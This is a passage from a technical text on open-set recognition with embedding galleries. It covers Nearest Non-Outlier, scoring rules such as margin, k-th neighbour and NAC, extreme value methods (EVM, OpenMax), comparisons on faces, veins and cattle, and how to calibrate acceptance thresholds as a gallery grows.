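Images that a system rejects as unknown can be used to add new classes. Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* describes a repeating cycle in which the system labels new objects "unknown", people collect and label the rejected images, and the system enrols each new class that has enough examples.

This cycle only picks up objects that the system rejects, so it misses new objects that the system mistakes for known ones. The impact driver scored 0.88 as a drill, so nobody would have found it among the rejections. To find such lookalikes, an operator also has to inspect a sample of the accepted matches.

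Bendale and Boult's method for this cycle, Nearest Non-Outlier, adds a distance limit to the nearest class mean. Its score for class i is:

f_i(x) = Z · (1 − d(x, μ_i) / τ)

Here d is the distance from the query x to the class mean μ_i after a learned linear transformation, τ is the distance limit, and Z is a positive constant shared by all classes. With τ = 10, a query at distance 6 scores 0.4Z and one at distance 12 scores −0.2Z. The system picks the class with the highest score, or returns "unknown" if no score is above zero. Adding a class requires adding its mean to the list.

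They chose this score because softmax, the usual way of turning distances into probabilities, works badly when classes are added or removed. It forces the probabilities of the enrolled classes to add up to 1. Suppose a gallery contains only drills and kettles, and a photograph of a drill is at squared distances of 2 and 8 from their respective means. If each class gets a weight of e^(−d²/2), the probability of "drill" is 95 per cent. Adding an impact driver class, whose mean is at a squared distance of 3 from the photograph, lowers that probability to 60 per cent, although the photograph and the drill references have not changed.

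The softmax also gives high probabilities to objects that are far from every class mean. An object at squared distances of 100 and 110 from the two original means would get a probability of over 99 per cent for the nearer one. Nearest Non-Outlier would reject the object with any sensible distance limit.

Bendale and Boult trained the transformation on 200 ImageNet classes and then enrolled 300 more. When they tested the system on these 500 classes and 500 unknown ones, it was about 74 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than the plain nearest class mean. The plain method gets every unknown image wrong because it cannot answer "unknown", so the comparison mainly shows that some rejection is better than none. On known classes alone, the two methods performed about equally.

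De Rosa and colleagues criticised keeping the transformation and the threshold fixed as the gallery grew. They updated the transformation with each labelled image, which is a form of retraining, and based the threshold on a running average of recent confidence scores. In a test without unknowns that grew from 20 classes to 1,000, their version of the nearest class mean reached 19 per cent accuracy, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier version that kept its initial transformation. That initial transformation was learned from only 20 classes, so a modern encoder with broad training should suffer less.

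Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving from Unknown to Known*, retrain the whole encoder whenever new classes arrive. They keep only 20 images of each old class, so the training images are mostly new. This shifts the embeddings of the old classes and blurs the boundaries between them, a problem known as forgetting. To limit it, they fix a set of equally spaced directions in advance and assign one to each class as it arrives. The training loss ignores the unassigned directions, which leaves room in those directions for unknown objects.

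The experiment started with 20 CIFAR-100 classes and added the rest in stages. At each stage, the unknown images came from the classes due to be added next. After eight stages, the method reached 48.5 per cent accuracy on known classes and an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 36.2 per cent and 0.60 for ordinary training with the same number of stored images. When the classes were added in four stages instead of eight, the method finished with 57.7 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.65.

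The gains are clear in naming but small in rejection, and an AUROC of 0.62 isn't far above chance. Yang and colleagues trained their networks on very small images and did not test a gallery with a frozen general-purpose encoder, so their results don't show which approach is better. The results do show that retraining can make a system worse at recognising classes it learned earlier, a risk that a frozen encoder avoids.

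### Training a small adapter on the gallery

An operator can also keep the encoder frozen and train a small network, called an adapter, on its output. The adapter that He and colleagues trained for 3D objects was meant to work on new classes without retraining. Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, instead trained an adapter to distinguish the people in a particular gallery, so it has to be retrained whenever someone joins. Training took between 20 minutes and three hours on one graphics card, depending on the dataset.

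The training data also include "negatives", faces of people outside the gallery. For an enrolled person, the loss falls as the probability of the right identity rises, and it includes a margin much like ArcFace's. For a negative, the loss is lowest when every enrolled person gets the same probability. With three people enrolled, a negative that gets probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 2.03, while one that gets a third for each has the minimum loss of 1.10. After training, Vareto and colleagues use the adapted embeddings to compare queries with one prototype per person.

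The table gives the percentage of enrolled people the system named correctly at 1 per cent FPIR. UCCS contains surveillance photographs of students, and LFW contains fairly clear press-style portraits. IJB-C has clear gallery photographs, but many of its queries are blurred video frames.

| Faces and encoder | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| UCCS, VGGFace2 | 44.9 | 56.7 |
| UCCS, ArcFace | 70.1 | 73.3 |
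| LFW, VGGFace2 | 90.9 | 82.9 |
| LFW, ArcFace | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| IJB-C, VGGFace2 | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| IJB-C, ArcFace | 77.2 | 70.6 |

The adapter helped on UCCS, where each person had about 20 photographs and the negatives came from the same cameras. It made results worse on LFW, which had only three photographs per person. On IJB-C, it helped the weaker encoder and hurt the stronger one. Vareto and colleagues suggest that the adapter fitted the clear gallery photographs too closely and then rejected blurred queries of the same people.

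The choice of negatives seems to matter a lot. The adapter did better on IJB-C when the negatives came from IJB-C instead of LFW, but some of the people in those negatives also appeared as unknowns in the test. Vareto and colleagues acknowledge that a real watch-list would rarely have this advantage. None of these tests involved objects, but a workshop with 20 photographs of each tool, and many pictures of other tools taken by the same camera, would have the conditions in which the adapter worked best.

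### The costs that remain

Adding references can't separate two classes that the encoder doesn't distinguish. Before using the new impact driver class, the operator can remove each of its references in turn and query the rest of the gallery with it. If many of them match drills, more photographs from the same angles are unlikely to help. The operator may have to merge the two classes under a broader label, photograph a more distinctive part of the tool, or choose another encoder.

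Embeddings from different encoders are not comparable, so an operator who replaces the encoder has to run every reference through the new one, rebuild the prototypes and set the threshold again. This is only possible if someone kept the photographs. Mojžíšek and Hůla count it as an advantage that their gallery stores only embeddings, which saves disk space, but a gallery without photographs only works with the encoder that produced it. Retraining an adapter also changes every embedding it produces, but the operator can save time by keeping the frozen encoder's outputs and passing them through the new adapter.

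A labelling mistake in the gallery produces the same wrong name repeatedly. If someone files a photograph of a hammer under "drill", a similar view of that hammer may score 0.95 against it, which is high enough to pass the threshold, and the system will answer "drill". Averaging the embeddings in each class helps in this case. If nine drill embeddings point in the same direction and the hammer's lies at a right angle to them, the mean of all ten is only about 6 degrees from the drill direction, and the hammer scores 0.11 against it. But averaging would hardly help if the mislabelled photograph showed an impact driver, which already resembles the drill.

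If the gallery stores every reference, the recogniser can require two references from the same class to pass the threshold before accepting a match, but this may reject unusual views that only one reference covers. Comparing each new reference with the whole gallery is also worthwhile, with a person reviewing any whose closest matches have a different label. This check can also reveal some deliberate tampering, which a later section covers.

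Bendale and Boult assumed perfect labels in their experiments, so they did not measure how much harm labelling mistakes do. They warn that errors would compound if the system's own answers were used as labels in later rounds. In a gallery, an impact driver wrongly accepted as a drill could become a new "drill" reference and match more impact drivers. A person should therefore confirm every image before it enters the gallery, even those the system accepted with a high score.

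Adding a class can change the results for older ones, even when the new class is labelled correctly. The drill's cosine similarity to its own references stays the same when the impact driver is added to the gallery, but its margin over the second-best class shrinks because the impact driver is a much closer match than the previous second-best class. A rule that rejects small margins may then start rejecting real drills. False acceptances can also rise as the gallery grows (see the section on thresholds).

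## Scoring whether a query matches anything in the gallery

For each query, the recogniser must turn a list of similarities to the gallery into one number that it can compare with a threshold. Different ways of doing this can rank the same two queries in opposite orders. In the invented example below, each class's score is the query's similarity to the closest of its five reference photographs.

| Query | Best class | Second-best class |
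|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.81 |

B is slightly closer to its best class than A is, but it is almost as close to another class.

### Top-1 similarity

The simplest score is the similarity of the best match:

top-1 = max_j cos(z, g_j)

Top-1 similarity gives A 0.82 and B 0.84, so any threshold that accepts A also accepts B. It is good at rejecting objects that resemble nothing in the gallery, but it assumes that a similarity of 0.80 means the same for every class and photograph, which is often false. A blurred picture of a known object may score 0.70, while an unknown object may score 0.80 partly because it lies on the same bench in the same light as the references. Some classes also get higher scores than others (see the section on lookalikes).

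The length of an embedding can help distinguish known objects from unknown ones, but cosine similarity ignores it. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (BC, Chaudhary and Nepal, 2026) describes a gallery-based recogniser that identifies cattle by the ridges on their muzzles. The average embedding length was 22.7 for enrolled animals and 19.6 for the others. However, the encoder had been trained on the enrolled animals, so the gap may be smaller for animals enrolled after training.

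### The margin

The margin compares the similarities of the two best classes, s_1 and s_2:

margin = s_1 − s_2

A's margin is 0.27 and B's is 0.03, so A ranks far above B on this score. The idea is that a known object should be much closer to its own class than to any other. Face data support this. Park, Park and Teoh (2023) measured the angles between queries and the prototypes of enrolled people in *Open-Set Face Identification on Few-Shot Gallery by Fine-Tuning*. With one encoder, enrolled people were on average 50.7 degrees from the nearest prototype and 64.0 degrees from the next. For strangers, the two angles were 63.8 and 66.0 degrees.

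Subtraction also cancels anything that raises all the similarities equally. If a plain grey background adds 0.10 to a query's similarity to every reference, the query's top-1 score rises by 0.10 but its margin stays the same.

The drawback is that the margin doesn't measure how good the best match is. An object whose two best matches score 0.45 and 0.10 has a margin of 0.35, which is larger than A's, although it isn't close to anything in the gallery. A rule based on the margin alone would accept it.

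Known objects can also have tiny margins if the gallery contains near-identical classes. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, enrolled small bronze statues from the streets of Wrocław, many of them made in matching series. In one example, the correct group of statues scored higher than its rivals only in the third decimal place. Even so, the margin was better than top-1 similarity at rejecting unknown statues with all four main encoders.

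Systems that measure distance to prototypes have an equivalent rule. In *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning*, Wang, Liao and Gan (2023) identify radio transmitters by their signals. They take the squared distance to the second-nearest prototype and subtract the squared distance to the nearest. If all the vectors have length 1, this difference is twice the cosine margin. They adapted the rule from closed-set recognition, where it was meant to reject ambiguous inputs.

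### Distance to the k-th neighbour

A query can score highly because it happens to resemble one odd reference, such as a mislabelled photograph. The k-th-neighbour score guards against this by looking further down the list. It ranks all the references by their distance from the query and uses the distance to the one in position k:

r_k = ‖z − z_(k)‖

A small r_k means that at least k references are close to the query. Suppose the five closest references to query A have similarities of 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, and all belong to one class. The five closest to query B have similarities of 0.84, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and come from two classes. The fifth similarities convert to distances of 0.72 for A and 0.66 for B, which are their r_5 values. This score ranks B as the better match because it uses only distance and ignores the neighbours' labels.

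Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the score on networks trained on CIFAR-10. They set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of known images, which requires no unknown examples. With a contrastively trained network, the score accepted 11.1 per cent of images from five unrelated collections, compared with 16.5 per cent for a score that models each class as a normal distribution. When the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10, the rates rose to 38.8 and 45.5 per cent.

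These results don't transfer directly to a small gallery. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with 5,000 training images per class. Kargın's statues have a median of four photographs each, so the fifth neighbour of a typical query must show a different statue. The score also favours classes with more photographs. An operator with few references could use k = 2 or 3 and count only references from the best-matching class.

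The encoder also makes a large difference. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) reports tests with 200 known ImageNet classes and 50 images per class. The k-th-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.957 with DINOv2 but only 0.829 with the newer DINOv3. With two versions of CLIP, it was 0.619 and 0.832. Another distance-based score reached 0.938 with DINOv3, so that encoder's features contained useful information about unknowns. An operator who replaces the encoder should therefore compare the scores again.

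### Neighbourhood Aware Cosine

Park and colleagues proposed a score that compares the best match with a larger group of rivals. For a query p and its best-matching prototype g_i, Neighbourhood Aware Cosine (NAC) is:

NAC = e^(cos(p, g_i)) / Σ e^(cos(p, g_j))

The sum covers the k prototypes closest to the query, including the best match. With k = 2, the score depends only on the margin, and it is 0.57 for A and 0.51 for B.

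Park and colleagues used k = 16. Suppose the fourteen other classes in the sum each have a similarity of 0.40 to both queries. A and B then get nearly equal scores, 0.0912 and 0.0910, because one very similar class among fifteen hardly changes the sum. If five of the fourteen had a similarity of 0.75 to B, B's score would fall to 0.081. At this setting, NAC is therefore best at detecting unknowns that lie near a whole group of similar classes, such as an unfamiliar power tool in a gallery full of power tools. It is also weak at this setting when a query lies halfway between two people, which is the example Park and colleagues use to illustrate the score.

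NAC shares the margin's main weakness, which is that it does not measure how close the best match is. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the score unchanged. An object with similarities of 0.45 and 0.10 to its two closest classes and 0.05 to each of the other fourteen gets a NAC of 0.090, almost the same as A.

The next table applies three of the scores to five invented queries. The minimum values are 0.75 for top-1 similarity, 0.10 for the margin and 0.70 for similarity to the fifth-closest reference.

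| Query | Best class | Second class | Fifth reference | Top-1 | Margin | Fifth neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.74 | accept | accept | accept |
| B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | accept | reject | accept |
| Object unlike anything enrolled | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.38 | reject | accept | reject |
| Object like one odd reference | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.51 | accept | accept | reject |
| Impact driver | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.80 | accept | accept | accept |

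Requiring a query to pass all three tests would reject B and both objects below it, but would also reject more known objects. It would still accept the impact driver, which is close to all the drill references and far from everything else. No formula based on these similarities can separate it from a drill with the same similarities. The section on doubtful matches covers scores that use several encoders or estimated probabilities.

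### Open space risk

Open space risk, which Scheirer and colleagues made part of their definition of open-set recognition, is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space, far from all training examples. Geng and colleagues write it as:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the system would return a known label and 0 where it would return "unknown". O is the open space, and S is a large ball containing both O and the known examples.

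Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and a recogniser labels an area of 50 square units "drill". If only 5 of those units are near drill references, the open space risk is 45/50, or 0.9. A threshold that shrinks the accepted area to 8 units, including the same 5, lowers the risk to 3/8, or about 0.38.

Under this definition, the problem with using the margin alone on distances is that the accepted region has no outer limit. Points far beyond the drill prototype, on the side away from all the others, have very large margins and are therefore accepted. A threshold on the distance to the nearest reference limits the region.

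Open space risk has limited practical use as a measurement. Geng and colleagues note that it is hard to quantify because the unknown classes are unavailable during training. It also counts volume whether or not real objects ever fall within it. The impact driver lies close to the drill references, outside open space, so a system with no open space risk could still misidentify it.

### Why the tail of the distances matters

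A fixed threshold of 0.75 puts the same boundary around every reference, whether the nearest different object is a similar tool or a teapot. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, can be used to set each boundary from the data. *Surprise* (2020) lists floods, freak waves and large wildfires among its applications. An engineer designing a flood wall, for example, needs to know the river's highest levels rather than its average.

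The average distance from a drill photograph to photographs of other objects in the gallery mostly reflects objects nobody would confuse with a drill, such as mugs and kettles. The distances to the few closest photographs of other objects, which form the lower tail of the distribution, show where the boundary around the drill should be.

The central result is the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which concerns the largest value in each of many big samples of independent measurements. If the distribution of these maxima settles into a stable shape after shifting and rescaling, that shape is a Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull distribution. The central limit theorem is the equivalent result for averages. The Fisher–Tippett theorem also covers minima, since reversing every sign turns the smallest value into the largest. Because distances can't be less than zero, the stable shape for their minima is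 a Weibull distribution.

A Weibull curve gives the probability that a value is at most d:

F(d) = 1 − e^(−(d/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets where the curve rises, and the shape κ sets how steeply. At d = λ, the probability is always 63 per cent.

### The Extreme Value Machine

*The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) used extreme value theory to give every reference its own boundary. The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) works as follows for the reference closest to query A.

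1. Measure the distance from this reference to every reference of another class. With cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, suppose the five smallest are 0.48, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66.
2. Halve them, which places the boundary midway between the classes. The halves are 0.24, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.33.
3. Find the Weibull curve that makes these five values most probable. It has λ = 0.302 and κ = 10.9.
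4. For a query at distance d, calculate the probability of inclusion, Ψ = e^(−(d/λ)^κ).

Query A is at distance 0.18 from the reference, so Ψ is above 0.99. Query B is closer to its best reference, at 0.16, but references from other classes lie close to that one. If that reference's five half-distances are 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.16, the fitted curve has λ = 0.139 and κ = 7.3, and B's probability is only 0.06. The EVM therefore accepts A and rejects B at any ordinary threshold.

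The probability that a query belongs to a class is the highest Ψ among that class's references. If no class has a probability of at least δ, the system labels the query "unknown". Rudd and colleagues also discard a reference if another in the same class covers it with a probability of at least 0.5. In a test with 200 ImageNet classes, this left 74,845 of 255,224 training images.

Calling Ψ a probability overstates what it measures. It estimates how likely the query is to lie inside the boundary with the other enrolled classes, and doesn't take unknown objects into account. In a sparse gallery, these boundaries can be very wide. If the drill had the same curve as A's reference, Ψ would be almost 1 for the impact driver, at distance 0.12, and 0.53 for the hairdryer, at distance 0.29, although the plain threshold of 0.75 rejected the hairdryer.

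A crowded gallery causes the opposite problem. Enrolling impact drivers shrinks the drill's boundary, which helps keep later impact drivers outside it. But if the nearest impact driver photographs are at distances of 0.12 to 0.16 from a drill reference, the boundary shrinks to about 0.07. A drill seen from a new angle, at a distance of 0.09 (a similarity of 0.91), would then get a probability close to zero unless another drill reference was closer. Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't force the boundary to include any other examples of the same class. The system must also fit new curves for the neighbours of each new class, although this takes little time in a small gallery.

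The theory doesn't determine how many of the smallest distances to use. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) defines the margin distance using only the closest point of another class, but fitting a curve requires several. Rudd and colleagues chose the number by treating some known classes as unknown and testing different values. They chose 75 for a dataset of letters, or 0.5 per cent of the training examples, and 33,998 for ImageNet, about half of the training images, which is hard to call extreme. The theorem also assumes independent measurements, but photographs of the same mug are closely related. It is safer to treat the Weibull curve as a flexible shape that may work well than as a guaranteed description of the distances.

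### OpenMax and fixed classifiers

In OpenMax, their addition to an ordinary classifier, Bendale and Boult applied extreme value theory to the largest distances within a class, whereas the EVM applies it to the smallest distances to other classes.

OpenMax uses the classifier's activations, the numbers that its last layer gives to the classes before softmax. For each class, it averages the full list of activations over the correctly classified training images and fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances from that average, using the 20 largest in the ImageNet experiments. It then uses the curve to estimate how likely a new image is to be an outlier for the class.

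Suppose an image has activations of 10 for "drill", 4 for "kettle" and 2 for "mug". Softmax gives "drill" a probability of 99.7 per cent. If the curve gives a probability of 0.8 that the image is an outlier for "drill", OpenMax moves 8 of the 10 units to a new "unknown" class. Softmax then gives "unknown" about 98 per cent, if we ignore the smaller adjustments to the other classes. The system also rejects images whose highest probability is below a threshold.

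Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from 1,000 known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 artificial images made to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Part of this gain came from the artificial images, which OpenMax rejected particularly well. Bendale and Boult warn that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another species of shark.

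OpenMax suits a fixed classifier because its measurements depend on the list of classes. Adding an impact driver class adds a number to every activation list, so the engineer has to recalculate every average and curve after retraining. OpenMax also needs many examples per class, and five photographs are too few to provide the 20 largest distances. An engineer can apply the same idea to the distances between references and their prototype, but a curve fitted to three or four values is unreliable.

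OpenMax has performed poorly against other methods in several settings. In the plankton study described earlier, it rejected fewer unknowns than a gallery did. Wang and colleagues compared it with three newer methods on radio transmitters, with accuracy on known devices at about 90 per cent. OpenMax rejected 67 per cent of signals from unknown devices, and the others rejected 70, 77 and 90 per cent. Their own method had the highest rejection rate, and they report the best of ten runs for each method.

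### The 2017 comparison on faces

Günther and colleagues tested whether the EVM was better than a plain cosine threshold for face galleries. They divided the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) into three groups:

- 602 people with at least four photographs, whom they enrolled with three photographs each
- 1,070 people with two or three photographs, who were not enrolled but supplied one training photograph each
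- 4,069 people with a single photograph, whom the system met only as queries

The second group imitates airport staff, who pass the camera every day but are not on the watch-list. The third imitates passengers.

All the methods used the same 4,096-number embeddings from the VGG Face network. One applied a threshold to cosine similarity. Another used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which learns a linear transformation that draws images of each person together and pushes different people apart. Günther and colleagues trained it with one class per enrolled person and one more for the whole "staff" group. The last used the EVM with cosine distances. They took the 500 smallest distances for each reference and multiplied them by 0.7 instead of 0.5, which widens the boundaries.

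When every query showed an enrolled person, the methods were almost equal, correctly identifying up to 96 per cent of queries. When other photographs of the "staff" were added, accuracy at low false-alarm rates dropped sharply for plain cosine similarity, while LDA and the EVM did well. With the "passengers" instead, LDA also dropped sharply at low false-alarm rates, and the EVM beat plain cosine similarity at almost every rate. At an FPIR of 1 per cent, the EVM correctly identified about 60 per cent of queries showing enrolled people.

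Günther and colleagues concluded that thresholding raw similarities is a weak solution, but their comparison wasn't entirely fair. The EVM and LDA both used the extra "staff" photographs in training, but plain cosine similarity did not. The researchers also chose the settings for both methods on the test data because the dataset was too small to divide further, although they report that other settings changed little. With 4,069 "passenger" queries, an FPIR of 0.1 per cent depends on about four photographs.

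### Newer encoders

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with stronger encoders and much larger sets of people. Each enrolled person had three gallery photographs, and no one in the tests had been in the encoders' training data. CASIA-WebFace supplied 5,287 enrolled people and 5,288 strangers, and IJB-C supplied 1,765 of each. For queries showing enrolled people, the table gives the percentage that the system named correctly with the encoders frozen.

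| Faces and encoder | FPIR | Cosine | NAC | EVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, VGG19 | 1% | 53.0 | 55.7 | 57.8 |
| CASIA-WebFace, ResNet-50 | 1% | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| IJB-C, VGG19 | 1% | 45.6 | 51.9 | 53.6 |
| IJB-C, ResNet-50 | 1% | 48.1 | 54.5 | unclear |
| CASIA-WebFace, VGG19 | 0.1% | 25.2 | 25.2 | 37.6 |
| CASIA-WebFace, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 23.9 | 21.2 | 39.4 |
| IJB-C, VGG19 | 0.1% | 28.4 | 36.7 | 35.0 |
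| IJB-C, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 32.1 | 36.7 | 38.1 |

(The published table prints 38.1 for the EVM at both rates in the last setting, which is probably a misprint at 1 per cent.)

The EVM again outperformed plain cosine similarity, by the most at the strictest setting (6 to 16 percentage points) and by less than 2 points at an FPIR of 10 per cent. Extra data can't explain the gain, because this time the EVM learned only from the gallery photographs. NAC also helped in most cases, but Park and colleagues chose k = 16 using the test datasets, which may slightly overstate its benefit.

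BC and colleagues obtained a different result in 2026 with MegaDescriptor-L, a large encoder for recognising individual animals. In each of five trials, they enrolled 124 cattle and tested rejection on 75 others. For queries showing enrolled animals, the table gives the percentage that the system named correctly.

| Score | 1% FPIR | 0.1% FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 98.1 | 96.1 |
| Cosine minus average similarity to close rivals | 97.9 | 94.9 |
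| Cosine plus half the margin | 97.1 | 93.0 |
| OpenMax | 90.3 | 89.2 |

Plain cosine similarity was the best of these scores. OpenMax was nearly 8 points behind at 1 per cent FPIR, but it had only three distances per animal to fit its curves to. The differences between the other three at that rate are small, and at 0.1 per cent one or two photographs of unknown animals determine the threshold.

The margin clearly beat cosine similarity on Kargın's statues, but differences between that test and the cattle test could explain the apparent contradiction. The cattle encoder was trained on the enrolled animals, which tends to produce compact classes that suit a single threshold. Kargın used frozen general-purpose encoders, whose similarities may depend more on background and lighting, and the margin cancels some of that effect. Many of the statues also belong to matching series, so an unknown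 statue can be close to several enrolled ones from the same series.

Neither 2026 study tested the EVM, so neither shows whether its advantage extends to current general-purpose encoders. An operator can check this easily, because every score in this section except OpenMax's original form needs only the stored embeddings. The held-out tools used to compare encoders can supply the queries, with plain cosine similarity as the baseline.

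## Setting the acceptance threshold

The threshold of 0.75 in the workbench examples was arbitrary. Operators have to set the threshold from measurements on their own encoder and gallery, because the same score can mean very different things in different systems. Grother gives an example from face comparison with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and one from 2025 gave it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, at a level that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 0.562, a failed match.

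### Calibrating with left-out classes

To set a threshold, an operator needs photographs of known objects that aren't already in the gallery, and photographs of stand-in unknowns. These are classes that the operator could have enrolled but deliberately left out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build the gallery at the size it will have in use, without the stand-in classes.
2. Search it with both sets of photographs and record the best score for each.
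3. Plot the two sets of scores on the same axis. The known objects should mostly lie to the right, with some overlap.
4. Fix the FPIR that the application can tolerate, and find the lowest threshold that keeps the stand-ins within it.
5. Read off the FNIR at that threshold.

The invented results below come from 2,000 searches with stand-in unknowns and 500 with known objects.

| Threshold | Unknowns accepted | FPIR | Known objects missed | FNIR |
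|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 130 | 6.5% | 15 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 52 | 2.6% | 30 | 6% |
| 0.84 | 20 | 1.0% | 55 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.1% | 170 | 34% |

An operator who tolerates an FPIR of 1 per cent would choose a threshold of 0.84 and miss 11 per cent of known objects. If that is too many, the operator needs a better encoder, better references or better photographs.

As in the comparison of encoders, the stand-ins must include objects similar to those in the gallery, or the threshold will be too low to reject lookalikes such as the impact driver. Someone should also check the highest-scoring stand-ins before fixing the threshold, because some may be mislabelled. Grother lists one such error, enrolling the same person under two identities, among the causes of very high scores between supposed strangers.

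Testing a strict threshold takes a lot of data. If 20 of 2,000 unknown searches end in acceptance, the true FPIR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the FPIR is below 0.1 per cent, an operator would need about 3,000 unknown searches with no acceptances. These figures assume independent photographs, and 2,000 pictures of 20 tools give much less information than pictures of 2,000 different tools.

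An operator with few classes can leave out a different fifth of them in each of five rounds and pool the scores. Each round searches a gallery a fifth smaller than the real one, so the FPIR in use may be up to a quarter higher than measured. The threshold needs rechecking when the camera changes, as it does after enrolment or a change of encoder. A threshold set on clear photographs can fail badly on degraded ones, as a later section describes.

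### Calibration on vein patterns

In *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026) used this approach to recognise people by the veins in their fingers, wrists and hands. They kept about 30 per cent of the people in each dataset out of training and enrolment to serve as unknowns in the final test. They calibrated with "pseudo-unknowns", people from the remaining 70 per cent whom they did not enrol. The system stored one prototype per finger, wrist or hand and applied a threshold to cosine similarity.

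The table shows the results for four datasets. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. The numbers of images per class are averages.

| Dataset | Images per class | Right match ranked first | AUROC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCBNU_6000 (fingers) | about 10 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.6% |
| FYO (wrists) | 12 | 98.5% | 0.986 | 4.9% |
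| Dorsal (backs of hands) | 3.5 | 99.6% | 0.925 | 13.4% |
| UTFVP (fingers) | 4 | 91.5% | 0.790 | 31.5% |

On UTFVP, the threshold that balances the two errors would accept almost a third of unknown fingers and reject almost a third of known ones. Pilarek and colleagues blame the small amount of training data, which they think left the embeddings sensitive to lighting and other features of the camera. Their experiment can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of the camera, because the datasets differed in both. The total number of images can't be the whole explanation, because FYO has 1,920 images and UTFVP has 1,440, yet their error rates are far apart. The number of images per class fits the results better, although four datasets are too few to settle the question.

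Results for the backs of hands again show that accurate identification does not guarantee accurate rejection. The system ranked the correct hand first as often as it ranked the correct finger first on MMCBNU_6000, but its EER for hands was more than eight times as high.

Small datasets also make calibration unreliable. Pilarek and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of the known UTFVP classes for validation, about 38 fingers and 150 images. Even if every image had shown a pseudo-unknown, only one or two of them would have determined the threshold for an FPIR of 1 per cent.

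The study describes several ways to choose the threshold. One is to keep the false-positive rate within a set maximum, as in the procedure above. Another is to pick the threshold with the highest AUROC, but this can't work as described, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

Changing the scoring rule can also make known and unknown objects much harder to separate. Pilarek and colleagues averaged the three highest prototype similarities instead of using the highest alone. The right match still ranked first in 99.4 per cent of cases, but the EER rose from 1.8 to 18.8 per cent. Each class had only one prototype, so two of the three averaged similarities always came from the wrong classes.

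### How gallery size affects false matches

Each class in the gallery gives an unknown object another chance to match something. Let p be the probability that one comparison with a wrong class reaches the threshold. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that none of N comparisons reaches the threshold is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one false match is:

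FPIR = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million, the result depends heavily on N.

| Classes in the gallery | FPIR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

FPIR is close to N × p when that product is small. To keep FPIR the same, an operator who enrols ten times as many classes therefore needs a threshold at which p is about ten times lower. Grother and colleagues worked backwards from FPIR to p for a gallery of 12 million faces. They ran 331,201 searches for people who weren't enrolled, or almost 4 trillion comparisons. An FPIR of 0.25 per cent means about 828 false positives, or about one for every 5 billion comparisons.

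Tests that compare only two images rarely measure rates this low. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, argues that these tests should report results at one false match in 10 million and one in 100 million, although this takes a great deal of data. Klare works for a company that sells face recognition. By the formula, a false match rate of one in 100 million would give an FPIR of 1 per cent in a gallery of a million people.

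The comparisons in a search are not independent, because they all use the same query. An impact driver that passes the threshold against one make of drill will probably pass it against several others. Suppose a million-class gallery produces an average of one false match per search. If all the false matches come from one query in a hundred, with a hundred matches each, the FPIR is 1 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent expected if the comparisons were independent.

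The formula can also give too low a figure, because p is usually an average over random pairs, most of which look nothing alike. Grother tested a face algorithm at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. For pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country, the highlighted rates ranged from 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550. Similarly, p for an unfamiliar power tool would be higher in a gallery of only power tools than in a mixed gallery.

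Some false matches also persist at almost any threshold. Grother's figures suggest that about 0.7 per cent of people in the United States are identical twins. If a gallery held a random half of the population, about 0.35 per cent of searches for people outside it would involve someone whose identical twin was enrolled. Raising the threshold would prevent few of these false matches unless the encoder could tell twins apart. The same problem arises with objects when a product is sold under two names and only one of them is enrolled.

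For these reasons, the formula is useful for planning but can't replace a measurement at the intended gallery size.

### Errors per comparison and errors per search

Research on gallery size can look contradictory. Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2020), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, found that the EER does not change systematically as a gallery grows, but NIST states on its iris results page that gallery size affects accuracy.

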